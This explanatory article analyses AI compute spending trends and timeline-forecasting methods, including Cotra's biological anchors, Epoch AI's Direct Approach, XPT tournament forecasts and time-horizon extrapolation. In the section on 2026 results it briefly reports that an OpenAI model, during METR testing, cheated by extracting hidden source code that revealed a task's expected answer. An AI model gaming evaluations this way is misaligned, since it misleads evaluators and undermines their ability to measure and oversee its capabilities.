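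Epoch AI's example is OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times the date slips to about 2035. A simple calculation gives the same answer. Growth of 2.2-fold is about a third of a tenfold step, so each year of trend growth adds about 0.34 years to the lead time. If every year of trend growth then takes that much longer to achieve, the delay over the 5.3 years to 2030 is:

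½ × 0.34 × 5.3² ≈ 4.8 years

The estimate is sensitive to the assumed increase in lead times. If a tenfold increase adds only four months, which Epoch AI considers plausible, the delay is about a year and a half.

OpenAI has not slowed down yet. It planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, well above the 2.2-fold rate in Epoch AI's example. Companies are also committing money long before they know the returns, although the argument assumes they will wait. Some builders have been very quick. xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus data center in 122 days, and Oracle handed over 850 megawatts to customers in the quarter to August, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter. But Microsoft lowered its 2026 capex forecast because suppliers were late, and Meta does not expect to complete its largest site, Hyperion, until late 2029 or 2030.

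Lead times are most useful for checking projections for particular years. If a forecast for 2030 requires chips from factories that do not yet exist, construction of those factories has to start by about 2026, and a forecaster can look for the construction sites now.

### A growing share of a limited market

OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the industry as long as they can take chips from other users. If the two labs hold a share s₀ of the world's compute, their share after t years is:

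s(t) = s₀ × (labs' yearly growth ÷ world's yearly growth)^t

Epoch AI assumes that the labs start with 20% of the world's compute, and that their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's triples. Their share would then grow by a third each year, reaching 40% after about two and a half years and 84% after five. About seven months later it would reach 100%, and the labs could no longer grow by taking over other users' chips.

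The limit could arrive sooner. The five largest frontier developers used about 38% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If all five grew fourfold a year while the world's compute grew threefold, they would need all of it by the spring of 2029. The world's compute may grow more slowly than that. If sales of new compute grow only 2.2-fold a year, as the trends in capex and price-performance imply, annual growth in the total stock will fall to about 2.4-fold within a year. Two labs that start with a combined 20% and grow fourfold a year would then need all of the world's compute in just over three years.

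After that, the labs' compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply. To keep up fourfold growth, chipmakers would have to sell four times as much compute each year as the year before. Even if compute per dollar rose 30% a year, capex would have to triple annually.

AI spending can't keep growing this fast for long because the economy is too small. Epoch AI expected total AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output and 3% of America's. If capex then grew by 70% a year and world output by 5%, capex would reach 2.6% of world output in 2028, 6.9% in 2030 and 11% in 2031. All investment, including houses, roads and factories, currently makes up about a quarter of world output. AI could therefore take 7% only by displacing much of the other investment or by making the economy grow much faster.

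Spending on that scale is optimal in some economic models. GATE, a model of AI and the economy, implies that the best policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI today. Epoch AI calls this result dubious because no investor could be sure enough of the returns. When OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in 2024, investors and chipmakers did not take the figure seriously.

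### How earlier forecasts did

Arguments for a slowdown have a poor record so far. In a 2022 report for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Lohn and Musser argued that the growth of training compute could not last because training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large models caused congestion among the processors. They thought the slowdown might already have begun and expected researchers to turn partly to better algorithms and more specialized systems.

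Growth did slow, as they predicted, from about tenfold a year to about fivefold. But none of the three obstacles stopped companies from scaling up. xAI trained Grok 3 on a cluster of over 100,000 H100s, chipmakers tripled the world's stock of AI compute in 2025, and companies were willing to pay far more than in 2022. A forecaster who treated training costs as a ceiling would have missed most of the boom.

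Professional analysts also underestimate spending, even a few months ahead. TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) covered eight large cloud service providers (CSPs). TrendForce raised its forecast within a month in *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025), and again in February in *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026* (2026). It raised the figure again in May, when it also added ByteDance to the group. Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) reports the August forecast, and Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports the October one.

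| Date of forecast | Companies | Capex in 2026 | Growth over 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | Over $520 billion | 24% |
| November 2025 | 8 | Over $600 billion | 40% |
| February 2026 | 8 | Over $710 billion | About 61% |
| May 2026 | 9 | About $830 billion | 79% |
| August 2026 | 9 | $887 billion | About 90% |
| October 2026 | 9 | $957 billion | 106% |

The larger group explains only a small part of the increase. The October 2026 figures imply that the nine companies spent about $465 billion in 2025. Applying the original growth forecast of 24% to that amount gives $576 billion, so the different starting point accounts for $56 billion of the $437 billion rise. The rest is a real revision, although some of it comes from higher component prices.

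TrendForce had largely based its estimate on the companies' own plans, which were also too low. It has since raised its 2027 estimate from about $1.3 trillion to over $1.5 trillion, and last year's errors suggest that even this might be low. But the companies could pay for most of the 2026 increase out of their own cash flow, and they cannot do the same for 2027.

Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027, published in April 2025, did considerably better by extending trends in chip production and in the leading lab's share of compute:

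| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million H100e sold |
| Leading lab's average compute in 2025 | 1 million H100e | OpenAI: about 0.9 million |
| Leading lab's compute bill in 2025 | $16 billion | OpenAI: about $16 billion |
| Leading lab's compute bill in 2026 | $40 billion | OpenAI planned $50 billion |
| World spending on AI data centers in 2026 | $600 billion | Approaching $1 trillion a year |
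| Leading lab's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $50 billion | OpenAI: about $50 billion in October |

The match on the 2025 bill is partly luck, since another table in the same forecast lists $12.5 billion. Dean's biggest miss was world spending, which he underestimated by about 40%. He was closer on the amount of compute, partly because he expected the price of an H100e to fall faster than it did. Most of the forecast's bolder numbers, including a world stock of 100 million H100e and a $100 billion compute bill for the leading lab, are for 2027 and can't be checked yet.

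### Will growth break around 2028–2030?

Several of these limits fall within a few years of each other. On current trends, the hyperscalers would need about $1 trillion of outside money in 2028, the largest labs would have no more chips to take over from other users in 2029, and AI capex would reach 4% of world output in 2029 and nearly 7% in 2030. Epoch AI concludes that the labs' compute growth will slow within a few years unless AI transforms the economy. It does not expect progress to stop, because even if capex stopped growing, it would keep adding to the stock of compute for years.

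People who expect the growth to continue reply that AI revenue could pay for it. If a company spends 65% of its capex on servers that last six years and 35% on buildings that last twenty, and its investors want a 10% return, it has to earn about $190 billion a year after running costs for every $1 trillion of capex.

Cloud revenue is rising by almost that much. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud business took in $46.0 billion, Microsoft's Azure $33.2 billion and Google's cloud $30.7 billion. Together they grew by 56% in a year, which adds about $157 billion to their annual revenue. They earned this revenue on data centers from earlier years, when capex was much lower. Microsoft also has $677 billion of contracted revenue that it has not yet booked, and Oracle has $664 billion. Old chips are holding their value too. Oracle reportedly renewed or resold every chip whose contract ended in the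 quarter to August at 20% above the old price, although most were at least four years old.

But the labs are among the largest cloud customers and pay some of their bills with investors' money, so cloud revenue can grow without new demand from people who use AI. Revenue from the labs' own customers is better evidence. So far, it has grown fast enough to cover most of the costs at Anthropic but not at OpenAI.

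The effect of a slowdown depends on when it starts. The table begins with $1 trillion of AI capex in 2026 and assumes 23% growth once the slowdown starts, matching the trend in operating cash flow.

| Growth in AI capex | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total, 2027–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% a year throughout | $1.7 trillion | $2.9 trillion | $4.9 trillion | $8.4 trillion | $17.9 trillion |
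| 70% until 2028, then 23% | $1.7 trillion | $2.9 trillion | $3.6 trillion | $4.4 trillion | $12.5 trillion |
| 23% from 2027 | $1.2 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $1.9 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $6.9 trillion |
| No growth | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $4 trillion |

A break after 2028 removes 30% of the spending between 2027 and 2030, while a break after 2026 removes more than 60%. The earlier break looks unlikely, since Amazon and Alphabet have both said they will spend significantly more in 2027 and TrendForce expects growth of 60%. For spending to follow the first row, AI revenue would have to grow far beyond what the labs or cloud companies have earned so far. The most reasonable central case seems to be near the second row, with a wide range on both sides.

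## Estimating when spending will buy enough compute

A forecaster can turn a spending projection into a date only by also knowing how much compute it would take to train the AI system. In the oldest full method, the forecaster estimates this requirement, projects how much effective compute a developer could afford each year, and finds the first year when the developer could afford enough. Because every input is uncertain, forecasters usually repeat the calculation many times with different values. The share of runs in which a developer can afford enough compute by 2040, for example, is the estimated probability of that happening.

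### The calculation

If each input grows at a constant yearly rate, the waiting time is:

years = log(needed ÷ current) ÷ log(spending growth × price-performance growth × algorithmic growth)

Suppose that a system needs 10,000 times the effective compute of the largest training run so far. If spending on the largest run grows 2.5-fold a year, price-performance 1.4-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 10.5-fold a year. The wait is ln 10,000 ÷ ln 10.5, or about 3.9 years. If spending grows only 1.1-fold and the other rates stay the same, the wait is about 6.0 years. That estimate is probably too short, since labs with less new compute would also find better algorithms more slowly. If algorithmic growth fell to 1.5-fold as well, the wait would be 11 years.

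The requirement is the hardest number to estimate. An error in it shifts the date by log(error) ÷ log(yearly growth), so the same error matters more when the inputs grow slowly:

| Yearly growth (spending × price-performance × algorithms) | Gap of 1,000× | Gap of 10,000× | Gap of 100,000× | Effect of a tenfold error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 1.4 × 3 = 10.5 | 2.9 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years | 1.0 years |
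| 1.1 × 1.4 × 3 = 4.6 | 4.5 years | 6.0 years | 7.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 1.1 × 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.7 | 12.8 years | 17.1 years | 21.3 years | 4.3 years |

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known use of this method is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, released with the post *Draft report on AI timelines*. She estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

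Nobody knew how much compute that would take, so Cotra looked to biology for reference points, or "anchors". Three of her six anchors start from the amount of computation the human brain does. They assume a neural network that does about as much, and use scaling laws to estimate how much data it would need. The three differ in how long the network has to work on a task before it gets feedback. If that takes seconds, training needs fairly little compute, but if it takes months or years, each round of feedback needs far more. Another anchor is the computation a brain does while a person grows up, and another uses the human genome to set the size of the network. The most extreme counts the computation in all animal brains over all of evolution, which comes to more than 10^40 FLOP. Cotra divided 90% of her probability among the six and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too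 low, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*.

Her assumptions about what developers could afford appear in *Transformative AI and Compute* and in later comparisons of her forecasts:

| Input | Assumed growth | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $20 million in 2020 and $1 billion in 2025, then doubling every two years until 2040 | 1% of the largest economy's GDP |
| Price-performance | Doubles every 2.5 years | About a millionfold gain by 2100 |
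| Algorithms | Compute needed halves every 2–3.5 years | A gain of 10- to 100,000-fold |

Cotra based her spending limit on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, which each cost around 0.5% of American GDP for about four years. She thought AI would be worth more, so she allowed 1% for up to five years. Spending that doubles every two years from $1 billion in 2025 would reach about $180 billion in 2040. With 3% yearly growth, 1% of American GDP would be roughly $380 billion by then, so spending would reach the limit a few years later.

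Cotra built her price forecast from separate improvements. Smaller transistors would give a factor of 3 over about 20 years, and chips designed for deep learning a factor of 6. Three changes in how companies make and pay for chips would each give a factor of 2. Together, these improvements give a factor of 144. She considered this the least reliable of her forecasts, especially after 2040.

With these inputs, the chance that someone could afford the necessary compute was about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The formula gives nearly the same midpoint, about 2051. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and the middle of Cotra's range was very roughly twelve orders of magnitude higher. Under her inputs, effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year until 2025 and 2.2-fold a year after that.

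Developers may not complete a training run as soon as they can afford it. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes Cotra's caveats about her own model. She expected it to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the next few years, because developers would also need data, testing and regulatory approval. She expected it to understate the chance in the long run, because someone would probably have found a completely different route by then. For the period in between, 10 to 50 years out, she treated the model's output as a rough timeline, with a median of 2050.

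In August 2022 Cotra moved her median estimate earlier, to 2040, mainly because she now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could quickly develop the rest, and that this would take less training on long tasks. She also raised her estimate of compute per dollar almost tenfold, because newer chips were 2–3 times as powerful, large companies paid one-third to one-half of the rental prices she had used, and developers used their chips more efficiently. At her growth rates, a tenfold correction moves the forecast only about three years earlier.

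### What went wrong

Cotra predicted spending and chip prices fairly closely, but her median forecast now looks much too late. The blogger Scott Alexander explains why in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), drawing on John Crox's comparison of forecast and actual inputs. Effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra's inputs implied 3.6-fold. She expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but they improved threefold, and that difference accounts for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale.

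Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this input. She relied mainly on an image recognition study that found the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress toward transformative AI, because researchers can't aim directly at a system nobody has built, as they can at a narrow benchmark. This adjustment increased her error, but even the unadjusted rate of 1.7-fold a year was too low. Alexander explains that measured algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and that matching AlexNet had become easy.

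At 10.7-fold annual growth from 2020, an increase of twelve orders of magnitude would take until about 2032, almost twenty years less than at Cotra's rates. Crox put current figures into a 2023 extension of the model, in which AI speeds up its own research, and got 2030. That date is close to what many forecasters now expect, but the agreement does not show that the compute requirement was right, because nobody has trained a transformative system yet.

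### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI published a model that bases its compute requirement on language models rather than the human brain. The requirement is the compute needed to train a language model to write scientific papers that an expert could not tell from human ones. An AI that could write such papers could presumably do much of the research behind them.

The calculation starts from a scaling law for the loss L of a language model:

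L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, and researchers fit the other constants to past training runs. The excess loss, L − E, measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge that a machine wrote the text. The judge therefore needs about this many tokens:

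tokens needed = ln(odds the judge wants) ÷ (L − E)

Human judges need more text than an ideal judge would to tell an AI's writing from a human's. In an internal poll, Epoch AI's staff estimated that they need 53 times as much, with a wide range. The staff also estimated how many tokens an AI must be able to write without a human expert telling it apart from a human, with an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000.

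With middle values, for example, a human judge must read 21,000 tokens to spot the machine, and an ideal judge needs about 400. For odds of nine to one, the excess loss can then be at most 0.0056. With Epoch AI's constants and the best split between N and D, reaching that loss takes about 10^34 FLOP. Epoch AI regards this as a soft upper bound, since other ways to automate research may take less compute than imitating human text. On a logarithmic scale, it therefore moves the requirement two-sevenths of the way toward 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest run at the time, which gives about 3 × 10^31 FLOP. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, roughly what the model's other inputs imply, a developer could afford this around 2030.

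Spending on the largest run starts at $61 million in 2023 and grows by 146–246% a year. The ceiling is between 0.0137% and 1.46% of world output, or $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at the 2023 level. Spending approaches the ceiling gradually:

actual spending = ceiling × (1 − e^(−trend spending ÷ ceiling))

When the spending trend reaches the ceiling, the model puts actual spending at 63% of that ceiling. It draws thousands of combinations of inputs and counts how many have reached the required compute by each year. This gives a 57% probability of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050. The median year is 2029, with a tenth of the runs reaching the requirement by 2025 and another tenth after 2084. Epoch AI presents these figures as an extrapolation of trends, not as its staff's overall view.

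*XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* gives the model's original median as 2036. Epoch AI then made several changes, including the adjustment for the upper bound. In October 2023 it also replaced a spending growth rate of 34–91% a year, based only on the very largest training runs, with the faster trend across all significant runs. In the formula, this change alone brings the date forward by about two years. The technical appendix still lists the old rates, so a forecaster who rebuilds the model from it will probably get later dates.

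### What the tournament forecasters expected

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-range questions. Some of the questions were close to Cotra's inputs. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model and left her compute requirement unchanged:

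| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years (average to 2100) | 8.4 years |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Compute needed halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance of affording the compute by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 | 78% | 60% |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2050 | About 2090 |

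Hadshar gives the last date as about 2080 in a companion post.

The growth of spending made the most difference. At first, the superforecasters' total growth rate is not much lower than Cotra's, because their faster algorithmic progress makes up for most of the slower spending. With their numbers, effective compute doubles about once a year. But Cotra's model limits the total gain from algorithms. After that limit is reached, effective compute grows only through higher spending and cheaper computation, by about 1.3-fold a year with the superforecasters' numbers and 1.7-fold with hers. At 1.3-fold, each further factor of ten takes about nine years.

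The superforecasters did not believe the model's output. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was under 4%, while the model gave about 35% when run with their own inputs. The survey defined transformative AI as world output growing by more than 15% in a year, which many of them may have thought unlikely however capable AI became.

Their spending forecasts proved too low almost immediately. Many superforecasters had applied a modest multiplier to current costs. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in 2022, so OpenAI had probably passed the superforecasters' 2024 figure before the tournament ended, though the public did not yet know about GPT-4. Their numbers also imply that the largest run in 2050 will cost only about $300 million, but a frontier run already cost roughly $500 million by early 2026. xAI's Grok 4, from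 2025, would have cost about $900 million at $2 per chip-hour and 30% utilization. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was therefore within about a factor of two, while the superforecasters were too low by a factor of more than ten.

The superforecasters also underestimated compute per dollar. Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the best chips delivered about 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar by 2023. That was six times what the superforecasters expected for 2024 and already above Cotra's revised figure for 2025. Part of the difference arises because the question asked for retail prices, whereas large companies get discounts. Hadshar guessed that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $650 million, halfway between Cotra's cautious and central forecasts, and that guess holds up well.

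The superforecasters were closer than Cotra only on algorithms, although their question was about image recognition and the halving time they forecast was still too long. They also underestimated AI's abilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Across the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a simple extension of the trend. This somewhat supports extending the trend in spending too, at least over two or three years.

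### How much does the requirement matter?

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027, thinks such comparisons miss the main issue. He commented on Hadshar's post that the compute requirement is both the most subjective input and the most important. Using Cotra's other inputs and a requirement he found reasonable, he got a median of around 2030, and he said a more extreme requirement could make it arbitrarily late. Hadshar agreed that the requirement mattered more, but replied that the other inputs still move the median from 2050 to 2090 for anyone who accepts Cotra's range for the requirement.

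Kokotajlo is right that the compute requirement is a guess. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and that researchers have assumed rather than shown that matching it is enough for human-level AI. The Direct Approach bases its estimate on a measured scaling law instead of the brain, but it still depends on polls of Epoch AI's staff, who call the slowdown factor perhaps the most subjective number in the model.

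Alexander replies that the choice of anchors hardly mattered. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and the model gives nearly the same date if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network trained on tasks lasting hours to days. Removing the extremes therefore barely changes the median, but that stability doesn't help if the most plausible anchor is itself wrong by a factor of a thousand.

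How much such an error matters depends on whether developers reach the required compute before spending slows. The table starts at the end of 2026, with effective compute growing 10.5-fold a year. In the second column, spending growth drops to 1.1-fold a year after 2029. In the third, improvements in price-performance and algorithms also slow, to 1.2-fold and 1.3-fold a year.

| Gap at the end of 2026 | No slowdown | Spending slows after 2029 | All three slow after 2029 |
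|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000× | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 100,000× | 2031 | 2032 | 2038 |
| 10,000,000× | 2033 | 2035 | 2046 |

If a forecaster's estimate of the required compute is uncertain by a factor of 10,000, the possible dates span four years in the first column and seventeen in the last. Cotra's revised forecast has a similar shape. She gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050, so the probability rises by almost four percentage points a year in the late 2030s and one point a year in the 2040s. When readers questioned the sharp drop, she explained that the spending boom could not last unless it produced transformative AI. One reader replied that nobody can be sure when spending will slow, and that allowing for this would make the drop more gradual.

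Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2021 that biological anchors are for bounding AI timelines, not pinpointing them. The evolution anchor can serve as an upper bound on compute because evolution produced human intelligence, and a training process that used as much computation could plausibly do the same. But this bound gives a latest date only if developers can eventually afford that much compute. Using the superforecasters' most conservative inputs, Hadshar found only a 31% chance that, by 2100, developers could afford what Cotra's model requires.

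The method has done worse at setting an earliest date. Cotra's inputs gave only an 8% probability by 2030, a date many forecasters now treat as a central estimate. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the rates at which prices fall and algorithms improve. Cotra gave the compute requirement a range of many orders of magnitude, but gave almost no range to the input that turned out to be most wrong. Setting bounds this way requires wide ranges for these rates as well.

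Estimates of the required compute also narrow over time, because each increase in training compute that doesn't produce transformative AI rules out some of the lower estimates. Epoch AI accounted for this in the Direct Approach by reducing the probability of requirements below 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year for five years. That is above the middle of Cotra's range for the anchor based on a human childhood, about 10^28 FLOP, so that anchor now deserves much less weight.

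Some forecasters now base the compute requirement on measured AI abilities instead. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, uses the time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human and still be completed by an AI at a given success rate. It uses the trend on coding tasks to estimate how much effective compute an AI would need before a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Forecasters still have to judge which time horizon to require, but they can check each new model against the trend.

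## Turning compute growth into a pace of progress

A forecaster can estimate how fast AI abilities improve when compute grows at a given rate, instead of estimating how much compute an AI system needs. If compute grows half as fast, progress might slow by half, or by much less. Forecasters disagree mainly because some expect AI systems to do a growing share of the research, which could let progress outpace spending.

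### From compute to longer tasks

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, November 2025) derives a simple rule from two trends. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, found that the time horizon of AI agents on software tasks, at 50% success, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Over nearly the same period, OpenAI's R&D compute grew exponentially at almost the same steady rate.

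The derivation starts by assuming that the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, where A is again the state of algorithms and C is training compute:

Y = F(A · C)

The function F can have any smooth shape. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives the growth rate of the horizon:

g_Y = η · (g_C + g_A)

Here η is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. The next step uses the ideas-production equation without its labor term, so that in the long run algorithms improve at the rate g_A = (λ/β) · g_E, where g_E is the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of R&D compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, g_R, and:

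g_Y = η · (1 + λ/β) · g_R

Both g_Y and g_R have been constant, so η must have been constant too. That is only possible if F is a power law, like the simplest scaling law for loss. If F keeps this shape, the rule for forecasting is:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker put η at about 0.45 and λ/β at about 0.95. With unchanged algorithms, ten times the training compute would therefore make the time horizon 2.8 times as long. If experimental compute also grew tenfold and algorithms improved in response, the horizon would be nearly eight times as long.

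The two trends don't prove that compute drives the time horizon, because any two quantities that grow steadily, such as OpenAI's headcount and the time horizon, have a constant ratio of growth rates. The causal claim depends on the assumption that experimental compute, not labor, limits algorithmic progress. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out by construction a runaway process in which AI improves its own software without more hardware.

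### The test on Llama and Qwen

If η is constant, models that differ only in training compute should lie on a straight line on a plot of log time horizon against log compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker checked this with two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family comes in several sizes trained in nearly the same way. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

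This gave 30 data points across about four orders of magnitude of compute. The fit used one slope for all of them and a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that the starting levels left over (R² = 0.906).

The lines flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same text, which left the largest with too little text for their size and wasted some compute. Replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss raised R² to 0.949.

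A slightly curved line fits better still, with an R² of 0.972. The curvature matters for forecasts because it means each further doubling of compute brings a smaller gain. The paper does not treat its evidence as decisive, since it comes from two families of models and tests only the effect of training compute when algorithms stay the same. The more disputed claim, that experimental compute determines how fast algorithms improve, remains untested.

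The fitted slope also gives an estimate of about 3.5-fold a year for algorithmic progress. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of threefold, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

### What a slowdown does to the time horizon

Suppose that compute and the time horizon both double every seven months, or grow about 3.3-fold a year. Halving the logarithmic growth rate of compute means that it grows 1.8-fold a year, and the time horizon then doubles every fourteen months. Spending has a weaker effect, because chips keep getting better. If price-performance improves 1.3-fold a year, spending accounts for the other 2.5-fold. The table shows how long the time horizon would take to rise from a working day (8 hours) to a working month (about 167 hours):

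| Change | Compute growth per year | Horizon doubles every | From one day to one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3× | 7 months | 2.6 years |
| Spending growth halves | 2.1× | 11.5 months | 4.2 years |
| Compute growth halves | 1.8× | 14 months | 5.1 years |
| Spending stops growing | 1.3× | 32 months | 11.6 years |

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also did a rough calculation that included growth in the number of researchers, based on OpenAI's hiring rate. They found that halving compute growth would then cut the growth rate of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so the time horizon would double about every 13 months.

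For their main forecast, they used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. They assumed that price-performance would improve at its past rate and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, OpenAI's compute follows the old trend until about 2028 and then slows. AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 as on the simple trend. At 80% success, it reaches the one-month horizon seven years later than on the trend.

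Harder milestones slip more because a larger part of the way to them falls in the slow period:

delay = trend time remaining when growth slows × (old growth rate ÷ new growth rate − 1)

If growth drops to a third of its old rate, a milestone that was one year away arrives two years late, and one that was three years away arrives six years late. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so milestones at 80% success are further away when growth slows and are delayed longer. The curved fit lengthens the delays, so the one-week horizon at 50% success arrives seven years late instead of two.

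### The forecast against the record of 2026

We can't yet test the forecast against spending, because OpenAI planned to triple its compute bill in 2026 and projected a slowdown only from around 2028. But time horizons have grown faster than the old trend, at about tenfold a year according to *METR Time Horizons*, compared with about threefold before 2024. Part of the increase comes from METR's revised set of tasks, which shows a faster trend than the old set.

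OpenAI's compute did not accelerate to match the time horizon. If the old ratio still held, tenfold growth in the time horizon would require roughly tenfold growth in R&D compute, but the price scenarios for OpenAI's 2026 budget imply that its total compute grows between 2.4- and 4.1-fold. A forecaster who applied the rule to recent compute growth would have expected much less progress.

*METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning. Labs used to use little compute for it and then expanded it much faster than their total compute, which they can't keep doing once it makes up a large share of the total. If this is right, the old ratio should return, and the article expects that in 2026 or 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar argument in December 2025 and thought growth might start to slow right away, but new models had continued the fast trend by the spring. OpenAI's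 pretraining loss has also fallen faster since early 2026, which reinforcement learning cannot explain.

Nobody can say precisely how far the time horizon has risen since then. When METR (2026) released the revised tasks in January, it noted that relatively few of them were still too hard for the newest models. In June, METR (2026) began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The same month, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, though it judged the advance to be roughly on trend.

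METR also skips some models because its capacity is limited, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities most useful for AI research as improving quickly and getting harder to measure. A forecast that models will reach one-month time horizons is less useful if nobody can measure whether they have.

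### Models in which AI helps to build AI

Once AI systems do research, better AI speeds up the search for better algorithms, which leads to still better AI. How much this weakens the link between spending and progress depends on what research requires besides AI.

Tom Davidson built one of the first detailed models of this process in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He kept Cotra's method of estimating a compute requirement and divided AI research and hardware design into many tasks. In his model, AI takes over more of these tasks as effective compute rises, and research effort depends on human labor, AI labor and the compute available for experiments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years.

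With Davidson's original settings, the model gave 2040 as the date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything people can. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and that updating them brings the date forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. This moves the date by roughly a decade, but because the update changed compute and algorithms together, it does not show how much of the shift is due to spending.

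Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) adds the rest of the economy. Investment builds up effective compute, which lets AI do more of people's work. This raises economic output, and some of the extra output pays for more investment. With median settings, GATE reaches AGI in 2034. A forecaster can't test a spending cut simply by entering a lower figure, because the model calculates investment as the amount a planner should choose to maximize people's consumption over time. A date that depends on the $25 trillion of investment it calculates for today is probably too early, unless some other setting is too cautious.

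### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its own forecasting model in December 2025. In this model, compute goes into training models, running experiments and running AI coders. Labor consists of human and AI coders and "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. The main milestone is the "automated coder", the coding AI described earlier that a leading company would value more than all its human software engineers. The original version sets the compute requirement from the trend in time horizons alone.

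The project's earlier model, behind the AI 2027 scenario, gave January 2027 for a similar milestone when each setting was at its median. The new model gives December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the difference of about five years:

| Change in the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Smaller research speed-up from AI before it can fully automate coding | About 2 years later |
| Slower growth in the leading lab's compute and staff | About 1 year later |
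| Experimental compute added as an input to research | About 1 year later |
| Other revised estimates, mostly about time horizons | About 1 year later |

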